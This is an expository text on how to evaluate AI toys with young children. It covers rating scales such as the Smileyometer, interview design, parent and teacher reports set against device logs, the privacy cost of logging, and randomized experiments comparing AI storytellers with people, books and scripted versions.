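Researchers who want a rating often use the Smileyometer, a row of five faces with labels from "awful" to "brilliant". It dates from 2002, and its faces come from children's drawings. The middle face smiles slightly because children took a straight mouth to mean boredom or irritation. Three of the five faces therefore look at least a little happy, which leaves only two for a child who dislikes something.

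The Smileyometer's designers meant children to use it both before and after an activity, so that researchers could compare expected fun with experienced fun. In *Using the Smileyometer to measure UX with children*, Read and Horton (2025) reviewed 87 papers that used the scale in some form, and 54 of them collected ratings only afterwards. By their approximate count, only 13 studies covered three- to five-year-olds, with 171 children in all.

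Younger children often choose the happiest face on a rating scale. In one study that Read and Horton describe, 22 of 26 children aged three to five chose one of the two happiest faces. Read and Horton suggest that the products may deserve these ratings, because researchers avoid giving children anything unpleasant. Some children in a study of a robot did choose "awful". But in a study of online games, more than 40% of the seven- to nine-year-olds gave every game the same score, compared with fewer than 10% of the 12- and 13-year-olds. Enjoyment alone doesn't easily explain that. Young children may also want to please the adult who brought the games, or find five faces too many to compare and settle on the happiest.

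A child who first picks the top face, "brilliant", to show how good they expect a toy to be cannot pick a higher one afterwards if the toy turns out even better.

Read and Horton tried the scale with three- and four-year-olds at two British nurseries. The children learned about topics such as colours and hand-washing from tablet games, worksheets or an adult with slides, and rated each activity before and after doing it. Researchers read out the labels, and some marked the sheet for children who pointed. The children returned 117 usable pairs of ratings of a possible 168. The share of pairs that were "brilliant" both times rose from 14% in the first week to 40% by the fourth.

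Read and Horton conclude that children this young can use the scale with help and that they discriminate between the ratings, since they chose every face at some point. The first conclusion is sound if it means that most children could complete the sheet. The second needs stronger evidence, because children who pointed at random would also use every face. One researcher saw a child choose "not very good" after apparently having a great time, and another suspected that some children had understood only the instruction to point to a face. The rise in top ratings is just as ambiguous, because the children may have enjoyed later weeks more, grown fond of the visitors or learned which face adults like.

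The evidence is better for older children. Read and Horton had 135 children aged eight to 11 rate three physical games each. A plastic shark that snaps shut at random averaged 4.3 out of 5, while the other games scored between 3.5 and 3.7. The researchers had already noticed that children seemed to enjoy the shark most. Only four children chose "brilliant" every time. Li and colleagues are more cautious and consider the scale reliable mainly at ages ten to 12.

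Practice with the rating scale is the most useful adaptation for a younger child. In a robot study with four- to ten-year-olds, researchers first asked how much the children liked ice cream and broccoli, and how they felt when they stubbed a toe. A child who rates the stubbed toe "brilliant" has not understood the scale, and the researcher learns this before asking about the toy. Read and Horton also advise reporting the percentage of children who chose each face, because an average of 4 could mean that every child chose "really good", or that three-quarters chose "brilliant" and the rest chose "awful".

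### Ranking, choosing and doing it again

The Smileyometer is part of the Fun Toolkit, which also includes a ranking task and a question about repeating the activity. In This or That, a separate method, a child chooses between two products.

| Method | What the child does | Main weakness with preschoolers |
|---|---|---|
| Smileyometer | Points to one of five faces | Many choose the top face |
| Fun Sorter | Puts products in order, for example from most to least fun | Comparing several things at once is hard |
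| This or That | Picks one of two products | A child may like both or neither |
| Again Again | Answers yes, maybe or no to doing it again | Yes bias |

For three- to five-year-olds, choosing between two products is probably the best of these methods, because the child can point and can't say yes to everything. Read and Horton report that Zaman and colleagues (2013) found This or That better than the Smileyometer with preschoolers. Read and Horton object that the two games in that comparison were very similar and that the children gave no ratings before playing. The similarity could explain why the Smileyometer failed to separate the games, but the same difficulty applied to This or That.

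A child's answer to the question about doing it again is more convincing if she gives it by choosing what to do next. The researcher can put the AI toy and some blocks on the table, say there is time for one more game, and see which she picks up. Swapping the positions of the toy and the blocks between children prevents a preference for one side from looking like a preference for the toy.

Children sometimes reveal a preference without being asked. Read, Fitton and colleagues (2023) recall in *Small CCI*, an earlier account of the nursery study, that children who had not used the tablets immediately wanted to know when their turn would come. This is better evidence of appeal than a face an adult helped them mark. But the children with tablets also wore pink and blue earphones, which may have been part of the attraction.

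The same team collected answers without requiring children to write. Each child posted numbered cards into boxes that stood for, say, a colour or an animal, and the researchers later counted the correct cards. The cards showed which activity a child had done but not who the child was, which protected privacy but meant the team could not check whether one child had posted all her cards in the same box. The task tested what children had learned, but boxes with pictures of two toys could collect preferences in the same way.

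### Rewriting "Is the toy your friend?"

This question has several faults. It invites a yes, the child may use "friend" for anything she likes, and the answer doesn't show whether she is pretending. A researcher can learn more from a short sequence:

1. "Tell me about the toy."
2. Holding up a cup: "Is this a cup?" and "Is this a shoe?"
3. "Did the toy tell you a story?" and "Did the toy drink some milk?"
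4. "Does the toy get hungry?", "Can the toy feel sad?" and "Did people make the toy?", followed by the same questions about a spoon and a child she knows.
5. "Who are your friends?" and, if she leaves out the toy, "What about the toy?"
6. "How come?", after either a yes or a no.

The sequence begins with an open question so that the child's first words are her own. *And Then He Hit Me*, a study of interviews with preschoolers who may have been abused, describes an international consensus in favour of open questions in age-appropriate language. Fritzley, Lindsay and Lee defend yes-no questions, arguing that very young children often can't manage open ones. Following the open question with narrower ones makes use of both kinds, provided the researcher doesn't assume that a child who is silent after the first question has nothing to say.

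The second and third steps are control questions, whose answers the researcher already knows. If the film shows that the toy told a story, two of the four correct answers are yes and two are no. A child who says yes to everything then gets two wrong, and one who guesses at random has a one in 16 chance of getting all four right. The questions about the session matter because a child who is sure about a cup may still say yes to anything about an unfamiliar toy.

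In *Why Children Believe They Are Owned*, a study of four- to seven-year-olds, researchers asked four warm-up questions of this kind and excluded 21 of 83 children for one-sided answers. Because excluding a quarter of the children could distort the results, the researchers also repeated the analysis with them included. The main pattern held, but the differences between ages changed. Evaluators should also publish their results both with and without the excluded children.

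The fourth step is to ask about particular properties rather than whether the toy is a friend. A researcher learns much more from a child who says a toy can be sad but never hungry than from one who only says it is a friend. In *Preschoolers' and Adults' Animism Tendencies Toward a Humanoid Robot*, Okanda, Taniguchi and colleagues distinguished biological properties, psychological properties and those of a manufactured object, and questioned three-year-olds, five-year-olds and adults before and after they spent time with the robot. Children do make such distinctions. In a 2007 study by Jipson and Gelman, three- to five-year-olds were less likely to attribute biological properties to a robot dog than to a living animal, but the four- and five-year-olds were more likely to attribute thoughts or feelings to it than to an ordinary object.

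The interviewer asks the final question whether the child says yes or no, so that saying no doesn't end the conversation sooner. Researchers did the same in *Japanese and Canadian Children's Beliefs about Child and Adult Knowledge*, partly to discourage yes bias. *Children Change Their Answers in Response to Neutral Follow-Up Questions*, which tested preschoolers with a sticker hidden under one of two cups, found that even a neutral follow-up may lead them to switch answers when the person asking already knows the answer. The interviewer should therefore record the first answer before asking "How come?" A colleague who was out of the room during play could ask about the session, because they wouldn't know what the toy had done.

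If a child says the toy gets sad, the researcher can ask whether it is sad for real or for pretend, varying the order of the two options between children. The answer won't always show what the child believes, since some children will keep pretending while they explain.

### Drawing, puppets and teaching

Some children say more when they have an activity to do, such as the drawing in the Cambridge interviews. A researcher might ask a child to draw herself and the toy, then say, "Tell me about this part." Her comments are the evidence, because the drawing alone is ambiguous. A toy drawn larger than the child may mean that it seemed important to her, or only that she drew it first and had little room left for herself.

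A puppet can ask questions that would sound odd from an adult. If it says that the toy eats sandwiches, the child can correct it without contradicting a grown-up. Two puppets can also disagree, one saying that the toy can see people and the other saying that it can't, so that the child hears both answers from characters of equal standing. The interviewer should vary which puppet speaks last. Puppets are less suitable for finding out whether a child believes a toy is alive, because she has to pretend that the puppet is alive while answering questions about the toy.

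Asking a child "Can you teach me how to play with it?" lets her show what she has learned about the toy, without a question that suggests the answer. She may show the researcher that the toy needs a shake to wake it, warn him not to talk while it is talking, or tell him to speak loudly because it doesn't hear well. The prompt works best if the adult follows her instructions exactly, including the wrong ones, and waits to see whether she corrects them. It measures what she thinks the toy does, not whether she likes it, since she may teach it very well and still dislike it.

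### The University of Washington design sessions

In participatory design, children try out technology and also help researchers judge and invent it. The University of Washington's two sessions used a form called Cooperative Inquiry, which treats children as design partners of the adults. During the sessions, eight children aged six to 11 went from being curious about AI toys to being hostile towards them.

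Each session lasted about an hour and a half. It began with a snack and a group conversation, continued with 45 minutes of play and design in small teams, and ended with a discussion. Researchers had a few prompts ready, such as asking the toy for a story, but the children could ignore them. The children wrote their likes, dislikes and ideas on sticky notes.

Children also completed comics about things that might go wrong. *Toys that listen, talk, and play* describes seven, each of which stopped at an awkward moment, such as when a toy repeated a child's secret to the family or demanded payment to remember her friends. Every child finished at least three by drawing, writing or telling an adult what happened next.

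The children began by asking the toy its name, birthday and favourite number. One girl was disappointed that it had no phone number, because she wanted it to talk to them at any time. A boy tickled its toes and wished it would laugh. Others gave it difficult sums. One boy cheered when it failed, and another found it "weird when a stuffie knows 12 times 12".

The toy was hard to stop. Facilitators had explained that the command was "go to sleep", but one boy tried "go to bed", then asked it to do so "for like two seconds". He later complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". Two boys called it advertising when a toy sent them to its companion app.

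The comics drew out opinions that play had not. In response to a toy that charged $4.99 to extend its memory, one girl questioned whether she should have to pay that every month. One boy drew himself throwing a toy in the bin for revealing his secret, while a girl thought it should apologise and decided to tell it no more secrets. The method let children consider a betrayal without experiencing one. But the researchers had chosen each fault in advance, so the comics can't show how often children would worry about such things unprompted. The boy who drew a toy in the bin also might not throw away his own.

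These results cannot be assumed to hold for four-year-olds. The youngest participant was six, and the researchers had checked the comics with children aged 10 and 12. To complete the comics, children had to follow a story across several panels and imagine a future event, which many four-year-olds would struggle to do even if an adult did the writing. The participants also belonged to a standing design group and were used to adults welcoming their criticism, whereas a four-year-old with a stranger is more likely to say that everything is good.

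The children's sarcasm, sums and views on subscriptions are therefore specific to their ages. But the toy has the same narrow stop command whatever the child's age, and a four-year-old may be even less likely to remember the exact words. A researcher could check by asking the child to teach them how to make the toy be quiet.

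## What parents and teachers report

A four-year-old can say whether she liked a toy this morning, but not how often she played with it last month. Researchers therefore turn to an informant, an adult who reports on the child, usually a parent or teacher. A questionnaire costs little, can cover weeks at home that no researcher could film, and can be used before a child can speak. For example, in Ofcom's *Younger phone owners, the rise of AI, and consumption over creation* (2026), 65% of UK parents of children aged six months to two years say that their child goes online.

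Parents are the best source on their own plans and worries. Common Sense Media's poll on AI toys questioned a nationally representative sample of 1,004 parents of children up to age eight, according to SSRS's *How Parents View AI-Enabled Toys for Young Children*. CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026) reports that only 19% would "at least somewhat" like such a toy to act as a companion. An evaluator can take that answer largely at face value. Parents are less reliable on how long a child talks to the toy or whether it has improved her speech.

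### Sources of error

*Longitudinal associations between child, parenting, home and neighbourhood factors*, a study of screen time between the ages of four and seven, explains that parents' estimates can be too high or too low because parents misremember, want to make a good impression, or didn't see what the child was doing.

Parents' recall is especially unreliable for anything a child uses briefly and often. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan, suggests in Mostafavi's *Parents Likely Misjudge Children’s Digital Screen Time* that phones and tablets are harder to keep track of than television because people use them in small bursts. A child might talk to a toy for two minutes before breakfast and five in the bath, and few parents would add those up.

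Much of the play may also happen out of sight. BSI (2026), the UK's national standards body, commissioned a survey of 1,000 parents of children up to age 16. According to The Independent's *New survey reveals half of UK children own AI-enabled toy or device* (2026), 54% would allow unsupervised play with an AI toy. A parent who hands over the toy and goes to another room to cook dinner doesn't see the play the researcher wants to know about.

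Adults also apply different standards. The parent of a single placid child and a nursery teacher who compares her with twenty others mean different things by "often gets upset." A parent who has bought a toy advertised as teaching words will listen for new words, and may credit the toy with words the child would have learned anyway.

Some faults don't occur to parents. *A Process Framework of Family AI Use in Early Education and Care* found that urban Chinese parents raised no concerns about whether AI gave accurate information, and attributed this to trust or limited awareness. A questionnaire that asks only "Have you had any problems with the toy?" would have missed any false answers the AI gave in those homes.

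### Parents' estimates against device records

Radesky, Weeks and colleagues (2020) recruited 346 parents of children aged three to five for *Young Children's Use of Smartphones and Tablets*. They recorded use with a tracking app on Android devices and collected screenshots of usage from Apple devices. *The New One-Eyed Babysitter* (Hlavinka, 2020) reports that the comparison with parents' estimates covers only 115 of the families. Of those parents, 35.7% underestimated their child's use and 34.8% overestimated it, with an average error of 69.7 minutes. By comparison, the children who had their own device used it for about two hours a day.

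Because the two kinds of mistake were almost equally common, they may partly cancel out in the average for a large group, but they don't for a single family. A study that sorted these children into heavy and light users by their parents' estimates would put many of them in the wrong group. Some of the children had also used gambling apps and violent games, which a question about minutes would not have revealed.

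*Comparing Parent Report and Telemetry Measures of Child Media Use* (Christensen, Silander and colleagues, 2020) compared the two measures in a more controlled setting. In an eight-week programme, 216 four- and five-year-olds from low-income families in five US states received tablets loaded with educational games and videos. Parents reported their children's use of these materials in a weekly online survey, while software on the tablets recorded it. The two measures correlated at 0.35, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that one measure perfectly predicts the other. Squaring the correlation gives the proportion of variance the measures share, so parents' reports accounted for about 12% of the variation in recorded use.

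In each of the seven weeks with data, parents also reported more use on average than the software recorded, which is a separate fault. If every parent had reported twice the true amount, the correlation would have been 1, but all the amounts would have been wrong. A high correlation is enough for an evaluator who only wants to know which children used a product more, but one who wants to recommend a daily limit also needs accurate amounts.

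*Estimating Young Children's Exposure to Food and Beverage Marketing on Mobile Devices* covered 75 children and found the opposite error. The median parental estimate was 24 minutes of screen time a day, compared with 66 minutes from screenshots of the device's battery records. The correlation between the two measures was 0.47. Parents therefore overstated the use of educational material supplied by researchers in one study and understated ordinary screen time in the other. A wish to look good would explain both errors, although the studies' questions also differed. It's hard to guess which way parents would err about an AI toy, since it may be marketed as educational but described in the news as dangerous.

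Parents in the same 75 families were much more accurate when they reported which days their child had used a particular app, which is easier than adding up the minutes. Their answers correlated with the device records at 0.84 for YouTube and 0.80 for YouTube Kids, though only at 0.42 for Amazon Prime Video.

### What parents know about children's use of AI

Most recent research on this question concerns teenagers. In *What parents say about their teen's AI use*, McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 American parents and their 13- to 17-year-olds. Of the parents, 51% said their teenager used chatbots, but 64% of the teenagers said they did. Only 18% of parents said their teenager did not use them, and about three in ten weren't sure. The unsure parents could account for the whole gap, so the main problem may be that parents don't know, rather than that they are wrong. Without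 a "not sure" option, many of those parents would have given wrong answers.

*What Parents Can See* (2026) reviews other findings on families with children of various ages. Xie and colleagues (2026) found that parents tend to think of AI as a learning tool and overlook its other uses. Liu, Wang and Yip (2026) found that only about a fifth of parents had talked with their child about appropriate AI use in the previous six months.

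A three-year-old has fewer chances than a teenager to use AI in secret, but she is also less able to tell her parents what happened. Survey figures on young children's AI use vary widely with the question. In Pew Research Center's *How Parents Manage Screen Time for Kids*, 3% of parents said their five- to seven-year-old used AI chatbots such as ChatGPT or Gemini. In a poll of parents of children aged eight or younger that THE Journal's *Research* (2025) describes, 29% said their child had used AI for school-related learning. The age groups differ a little, but the wording probably matters more. A parent might count a maths app that adjusts its difficulty as AI for learning but would never call it a chatbot. Neither question would reliably capture the use of AI toys, such as a talking bear. An evaluator can avoid most of this ambiguity by naming the product in the question.

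### How measurement error hides an effect

Suppose researchers want to know whether children who spend more time with an AI story companion have larger vocabularies. They ask parents about the time and give the children a vocabulary test. Errors in both measures will make the relationship look weaker than it is, and there is a formula for how much weaker:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

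Reliability here is the share, from 0 to 1, of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between children. If the true correlation is 0.40, and the reliability is 0.5 for the parents' reports and 0.8 for the vocabulary test, the researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.25 on average (0.40 × √(0.5 × 0.8)), and shared variance will fall from 16% to about 6%.

A real benefit or a real harm could therefore look trivial. Missing a harm is more worrying, because a company could present a weak correlation between use of its toy and children's distress as good news when the real cause was a poor questionnaire.

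The parents' reports in the SRI study may have been less accurate than this example assumes. They correlated with the tablet's records at only 0.35. If those records were perfectly accurate, a true correlation of 0.40 would shrink to 0.40 × 0.35 × √0.8, or about 0.13. It would shrink less if the records also contained errors.

The formula assumes that the errors in the two measures are unrelated. This assumption often fails when the same parent supplies both. An enthusiastic parent may overstate both how much the child uses the story companion and how many words the child knows, and the researchers would then find a correlation even if the product did nothing. It is safer to get the two measures from different sources, for example use from a log and vocabulary from a test.

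### Questions adults can answer well

Device records have gaps that only an adult can fill. Christensen and colleagues note that their tracking software could not record how children felt while using the tablet or who was with them. A parent knows whether the child took the toy to bed, asked for it at her grandmother's house or told her brother that it was lonely. Parents also remember what she was like before the toy arrived. They may be the only witnesses to rare events, such as a nightmare after one of the toy's stories.

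Developmental psychologists have shown that parents can report accurately when asked about things they know. The best-known example is the MacArthur–Bates Communicative Development Inventories, a set of checklists of early language. The American English form for children aged 16 to 30 months lists 680 words, and the parent marks the ones the child says. Scores generally agree well with direct tests of vocabulary.

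The checklist works because each item is specific, is about the present, and requires only recognition. Few parents could answer "How many words does your child say?", but a parent who sees the word "spoon" usually knows at once whether the child says it. Parents also don't have to remember when the child started saying it or judge whether she is advanced for her age. They find it harder to report which words a child understands, because they have to infer that from what she does.

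The method runs out as children grow. A four-year-old knows thousands of words, far too many for a parent to keep track of, so researchers studying preschoolers usually test vocabulary directly. But the way of asking carries over to an AI toy:

| Vague question | Question a parent can answer |
|---|---|
| Does she use the toy a lot? | Did she talk to the toy yesterday? |
| Has it helped her speech? | Which of these ten words from the toy's stories has she said this week? |
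| Is she attached to it? | In the past week, has she asked for the toy at bedtime? |
| Does it ever upset her? | In the past week, has she cried or shouted when the toy answered or when someone switched it off? |

Each question should allow "I wasn't there" as an answer, separate from "no". The question about ten words should also include some words that the toy never used, since a child may have learned the toy's words at nursery. These questions are examples, and a team would still have to check parents' answers against recordings before relying on them.

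### When parents and teachers disagree

Researchers who ask two adults about the same child often get different answers. Achenbach, McConaughy and Howell (1987) combined 119 studies of emotional and behavioural problems in children and teenagers. On average, ratings correlated at 0.60 when the adults had similar roles, such as two parents, and at 0.28 when they had different roles, such as a parent and a teacher. De Los Reyes and colleagues (2015) reviewed 341 later studies and again found an average correlation of 0.28 between informants.

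One explanation for the disagreement is that at least one of the adults is usually wrong. Achenbach and his colleagues preferred the explanation that children behave differently in different places and each adult reports what happens where they see the child. The higher agreement between two parents fits this view, but it could also arise because parents talk to each other and come to share an opinion.

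De Los Reyes, Henry and colleagues (2009) tested the idea with 327 preschoolers. They watched each child in a laboratory, partly with a parent and partly with an unfamiliar examiner, and recorded disruptive behaviour. Children who were disruptive only with the parent tended to have problems that parents reported, while children who were disruptive only with the examiner tended to have problems that teachers reported. Since the observers were neither parents nor teachers, this is good evidence that part of the disagreement reflects real differences in how children behave. It doesn't show how much, and the rest may well come from differing standards and error.

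Suppose a parent reports that a child has become more talkative since she got an AI toy, but her teacher has noticed no change. The child may talk more only at home, or only to the toy. The parent may be hearing what he hoped to hear, or the teacher may have too many children to notice. Averaging the two ratings would give "slightly more talkative", which might be wrong both at home and at school. It's more useful to report both ratings and then record short samples of the child's speech in each place. The teacher's rating has one clear advantage if nobody has told the teacher which children own the toy, because hopes for the toy can't then bias it.

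### The Cambridge survey of educators

Teachers and nursery staff can also report on their own profession. The University of Cambridge's *New project aims to understand how AI smart toys affect disadvantage* announced a short online survey for people who work or volunteer with children up to age five. The survey was part of the project that filmed children with the toy Gabbo. The researchers followed it with focus groups and a workshop, and 19 leaders of children's charities also took part in the consultation.

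In the survey, 69% said the sector needed more guidance on AI, and nearly half did not know where to find reliable safety information about AI and young children. AcademicJobs reports that 39 people responded, so 69% is about 27 people. A random sample of that size would have a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way. The researchers instead used an open invitation, which people with strong feelings about AI are more likely to answer.

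According to *Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, the consultation's published analysis, participants in the discussions feared unknown consequences, above all for privacy and safeguarding. They thought the toys might have a role in language and communication, but that friendship with them was inappropriate. They also worried that any benefits would go only to families who could afford the toys.

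These opinions are about a kind of product and don't show how any particular child behaved. They are more useful as a source of things to test. The University of Cambridge reports that one practitioner described a toy that children "think loves them back, but doesn't". An evaluator can ask children whether they think the toy loves them.

### Diaries and prompts

Parents have less to remember when they fill in a diary each day. *Overprotective parenting and preschoolers’ physical activity and screen time* uses data from the DAGIS survey of preschoolers, in which parents recorded their child's screen time for seven days. The researchers required entries for at least three weekdays and one weekend day, then weighted the weekday and weekend averages five to two to represent a full week. The diary's reliability when parents repeated it was 0.65. In the vocabulary example above, raising the reliability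 of parents' reports from 0.5 to 0.65 would lift the observed correlation only from 0.25 to 0.29. Repeating a diary can't reveal an error that a parent makes the same way every time.

The DAGIS diary counted only screen use that lasted more than ten minutes at a time, to spare parents work. That threshold is sensible for television but would be a mistake for a talking toy, because a child who has six five-minute conversations a day would be recorded as not using the toy at all.

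Diaries suit short trials best. In *ELLA*, Antony, Cao and colleagues (2026) placed a storytelling robot that runs on a language model in ten children's homes for eight days. The children were aged four to six, and their parents kept a daily diary, with a reminder on the fourth day. In a two-month trial, some parents would probably fall behind and fill in a whole week at once, relying on memory as they would for a questionnaire. A phone diary records when each entry was made, so researchers can at least see which ones are late.

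Researchers can also send short questions to the parent's phone during the day, such as "What is your child doing right now?" The parent has almost nothing to remember, but a question sent at a random moment will rarely arrive while the child is using the toy. If a child is awake for 12 hours and plays with the toy for 30 minutes, each question has about a 4% chance of arriving during play. With four questions a day for two weeks, about two would arrive during play.

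The prompt works better if it is sent when the toy's record shows that a conversation has just ended. The parent could then say who was in the room and how the child seemed at the end of the conversation. Any of these methods may change what it measures, since a parent who gets a question after every conversation will pay more attention to the toy and may start to limit the child's time with it.

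### Device logs and their privacy cost

Device logs are records of use that a product or tracking software makes automatically. They don't depend on anyone's memory or wish to look good, but they miss some kinds of use. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications Use Among US Youth* (Maheux, Akre-Bhide and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from Aura, a commercial monitoring app, for 6,488 young people aged four to 17. Only 12 of the 215 children aged four to seven (5.6%) had used a generative AI app, for an average of about ten seconds a day. However, the software mostly detected typing, and it missed spoken requests and anything in a web browser. Most four-year-olds can't type a sentence, so the figure is sound evidence that few young children type to AI but close to useless as a measure of how many talk to it.

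A log may also record the wrong child. Radesky's tracking app could not tell who was using a shared device. To deal with this problem, *Swipes vs. Strides*, a study of motor skills, asked parents how many of the minutes in a screenshot from their own phone were the child's, which brought back the guesswork the screenshot was meant to remove. An AI toy has the same problem in a home with two children. A conversation log also contains the speech recogniser's transcription of the child's words, including any mistakes.

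The most informative logs are also the most intrusive. In the school workshop where seven- to nine-year-olds designed AI toys, Xiao and colleagues stored 5,405 messages from children and AI characters, each with its content, its place in the conversation, the time and the toy's settings. They also kept every earlier version of those settings, so a researcher can trace a strange reply to the exact version of the toy that gave it. But the log also records what children said when they may have thought only a toy was listening.

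Older children's chatbot logs can contain very private material. *How US Youth Use AI Chatbots* (Maheux et al., 2026) classified young people's conversations with chatbots using the words they typed, and found themes of sexuality, romance and violence, especially among younger users. Public health researchers have good reason to want this information, though a child who typed those words might disagree.

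In the earlier study of 6,488 young people, parents had accepted terms that allowed scientific use of anonymous, aggregated data. An ethics board waived specific parental consent and the children's assent because it judged the risk minimal. That waiver is easier to defend for counts of minutes than it would be for a preschooler's conversations. Five of the eight researchers worked full-time for Aura.

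*Passive Sensing of Preteens' Smartphone Use* (Wade, 2021) describes a four-week study in which software on the phones of 67 children aged 11 and 12 recorded which apps they used, when and for how long. The researchers chose not to record language or location, though the software could have captured both. Afterwards, 85% of the parents but only 69% of the children found the tracking acceptable. Even in these families, who had all agreed to take part, parents' comfort with the tracking was a poor guide to how their children felt about it.

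An evaluator could answer most questions about an AI toy using only the start and end times of each conversation, the software version, and whether the child or the toy spoke first after a pause. None of this requires storing what the child or the toy said. If the words matter, the evaluator can collect them for a few agreed sessions, under the consent rules that apply to any recording of a child, and delete them once observers have coded them. The maker usually controls the log, so it is worth filming one session to check the log against.

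## Experiments that compare AI with something else

A device log may show that a child talked to an AI story companion for twenty minutes a day, and her parents may report that she knows more words than she did three months ago. Neither shows whether she would have learned those words anyway. To test whether the AI product makes a difference, researchers randomly assign children to either the product or a comparison condition, which is whatever they measure the product against.

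Random assignment, which is like tossing a coin to decide each child's group, matters because families who buy an AI toy differ from families who don't. They may have more money or more books, or a child who already loves to talk. Random assignment should spread these differences about equally between the groups, so a clear difference in results is hard to explain by anything except the product.

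### Choosing the comparison

The same product can look impressive or useless depending on what the other children were doing.

| Comparison condition | What the experiment can find out |
|---|---|
| A parent doing the same activity | Whether the product can stand in for a parent in that activity |
| A trained adult following the product's script | Whether it matters that a machine says the words |
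| A book, a video or an ordinary toy | Whether the product improves on what families already have |
| A scripted voice | Whether responding to each child adds anything to recorded lines |
| No new product | Whether having the product is better than carrying on as before |

A company will usually get the most flattering result for its AI storyteller by comparing children who use it with children who get nothing in its place, because an extra twenty minutes of stories a day may teach a child something whether a person or an AI tells them.

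In *Artificial Intelligence Enhances Children's Science Learning from Television Shows*, Xu, He and colleagues compared a responsive version of an American science cartoon with both a scripted version and the ordinary broadcast. They used two episodes, one about streamlined cars and one about snakes shedding their skin. In the responsive version, the main character, Elinor, stopped about ten times an episode to ask a question. Software transcribed the child's answer, sorted it into one of several expected types and played a suitable reply, with a hint if the answer was wrong. In the scripted version, Elinor asked the same questions, waited for a fixed time and gave a generic reply whatever the child had said. The team randomly assigned pupils at one school, mostly aged four to seven, to the three versions, and 246 completed the study.

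Children who saw the responsive version averaged 28.4 out of 45 on science tests straight after the episodes, compared with 26.9 for the scripted version and 25.1 for the broadcast. After adjusting for age, language and earlier science knowledge, the researchers estimated the responsive version's advantage over the broadcast at 0.32 standard deviations. That gain would move a child from the middle of a typical group to ahead of about 63 children in every 100.

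Children did 0.17 standard deviations better with the scripted version than with the broadcast, and 0.16 better with the responsive version than with the scripted one. About half the benefit therefore came from asking questions, which a toy with recorded lines could also do. If the researchers had compared the responsive version only with the broadcast, they might have credited the whole gain to the AI.

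The part of the effect due to the AI is also less certain than the rest. The researchers had excluded four children with very low scores, and when they included them, the difference between the responsive and scripted versions was no longer statistically significant. The children's behaviour makes a real difference more plausible, because they answered 78% of the responsive Elinor's questions and 69% of the scripted Elinor's. The two groups had been about equally willing to answer her first question, so the gap probably arose because children noticed whether her replies fitted what they had said.

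Elinor chose among prepared replies, and advisers had vetted her questions and feedback. The experiment is good evidence for carefully planned dialogue but provides little evidence about a generative AI toy, whose replies nobody has read in advance.

*Dialogue with a conversational agent promotes children's story comprehension via enhancing engagement* (Xu, Aubele and Vigil, 2022) reports on 117 children aged three to six who looked at a picture book while either a smart speaker or an adult read it aloud. Half the readings included questions and feedback, and half were plain. Combining the two choices gave four groups, so the researchers could separate the effect of the questions from the effect of who asked them. Questions raised children's comprehension by 0.51 standard deviations, while the choice of reader made no significant difference.

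The adult in this experiment was a researcher who followed the smart speaker's script exactly, so the results don't show that a speaker reads with a child as well as a parent does. The script made the comparison fair by giving every child the same questions, but it also removed much of what a parent could add, such as reminding the child of a vase they broke last week. With only about 30 children in each group, a modest difference between the readers could also have gone unnoticed.

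Random assignment doesn't guarantee equal groups at this size either. The average age ranged from just under 54 months to almost 60 across the four groups, and half a year matters a great deal at that age. The researchers adjusted for age in their analysis, as they had planned to do for language skills.

In *Chatbot dialogic reading boosts comprehension for Chinese kindergarteners with higher language skills*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues used the same four-group design with 148 children in Beijing, whose average age was nearly six. The children came from families with fewer resources, who may have less access to dialogic reading. The chatbot again supported children about as well as the human reader, but its effect on their understanding of the story depended on their language skills. Children with weaker language skills, who most needed the help, seem to have gained less, which an average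 for the whole group would have hidden.

*Parent-led vs. AI-guided dialogic reading* (2025) randomly assigned 67 children aged five to eight, who were learning English as a foreign language, to read with either their own parents or a language model built into an e-book. The AI group understood the story better, and did about as well as the parent group at learning words and retelling the story, both immediately and in later tests. Children reading with the AI also looked at the book more, while those reading with a parent showed more feeling and talked more about the story. The use of English may have favoured the AI, because a parent who is unsure of her English is easier to outperform than one reading in her own language.

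### One condition per child, or several

All these experiments used a between-child design, in which each child experiences one condition and researchers compare groups. In a within-child design, every child experiences all the conditions, and researchers compare each child's results across conditions. Talkative children then can't end up concentrated in one group, so a study needs fewer participants.

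When each child takes part in more than one condition, an earlier session can affect a later one, which researchers call carry-over. A child who tells a story to a chatbot after telling one to her mother has had practice, and may also be tired. The usual remedy is counterbalancing, in which half the children start with the chatbot and half with the parent.

Counterbalancing the order of sessions removes carry-over from the average difference only if carry-over is equally strong in both directions. Suppose children's stories are 10 words longer with a chatbot than with a parent, and practice in the first session adds 6 words in the second. The difference will be 4 words (10 − 6) for children who start with the chatbot and 16 (10 + 6) for those who start with the parent, so the average is 10, which is correct. But if practice with the chatbot adds only 2 words to a later session with the parent,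 while practice with the parent still adds 6 to a later chatbot session, the differences are 8 and 16, and their average, 12, exaggerates the chatbot's advantage.

Learning is particularly hard to study this way because a child can't unlearn a story before hearing it again. Researchers can divide up the material instead. *AI-enabled academic vocabulary learning for multilingual children* tested 31 pupils in Grades 2 to 4 in Sydney, roughly seven to ten years old, on 24 science words. An AI application taught each child 12 of the words in six sessions over two weeks, and the other 12 served as the comparison. This design can show whether the children learned from the lessons, but not whether they would have learned more from a teacher or a picture dictionary.

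*Tinker Tales* (Choi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) used a within-child design to compare two kinds of questions from a conversational AI. Ten children aged six to eight made up stories with the AI at home. They placed toy characters and tokens on a board, scanned them with a phone and talked to the AI about what happened next. The AI asked specific questions in one session, such as why the characters had followed a map, and general ones in the other, such as "Would you like to add something to the story?" Half the children had the specific questions first.

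Children added to the story in 100% of their answers about why something had happened, 90% of those about what else might happen, and 62% of those about the characters' feelings, but only 37% of their answers to general questions. The gap is large, but a child can decline a general question with a simple "no", which is much harder when the AI asks why. Some children who declined may have been satisfied with the story, and one said it was perfect. The percentages come from at most a few dozen answers of each kind, which one researcher coded and then discussed with the others. The work, which Choi and colleagues present as exploratory, suggests that a toy's maker can change how much children say by rewording a question, without changing the language model.

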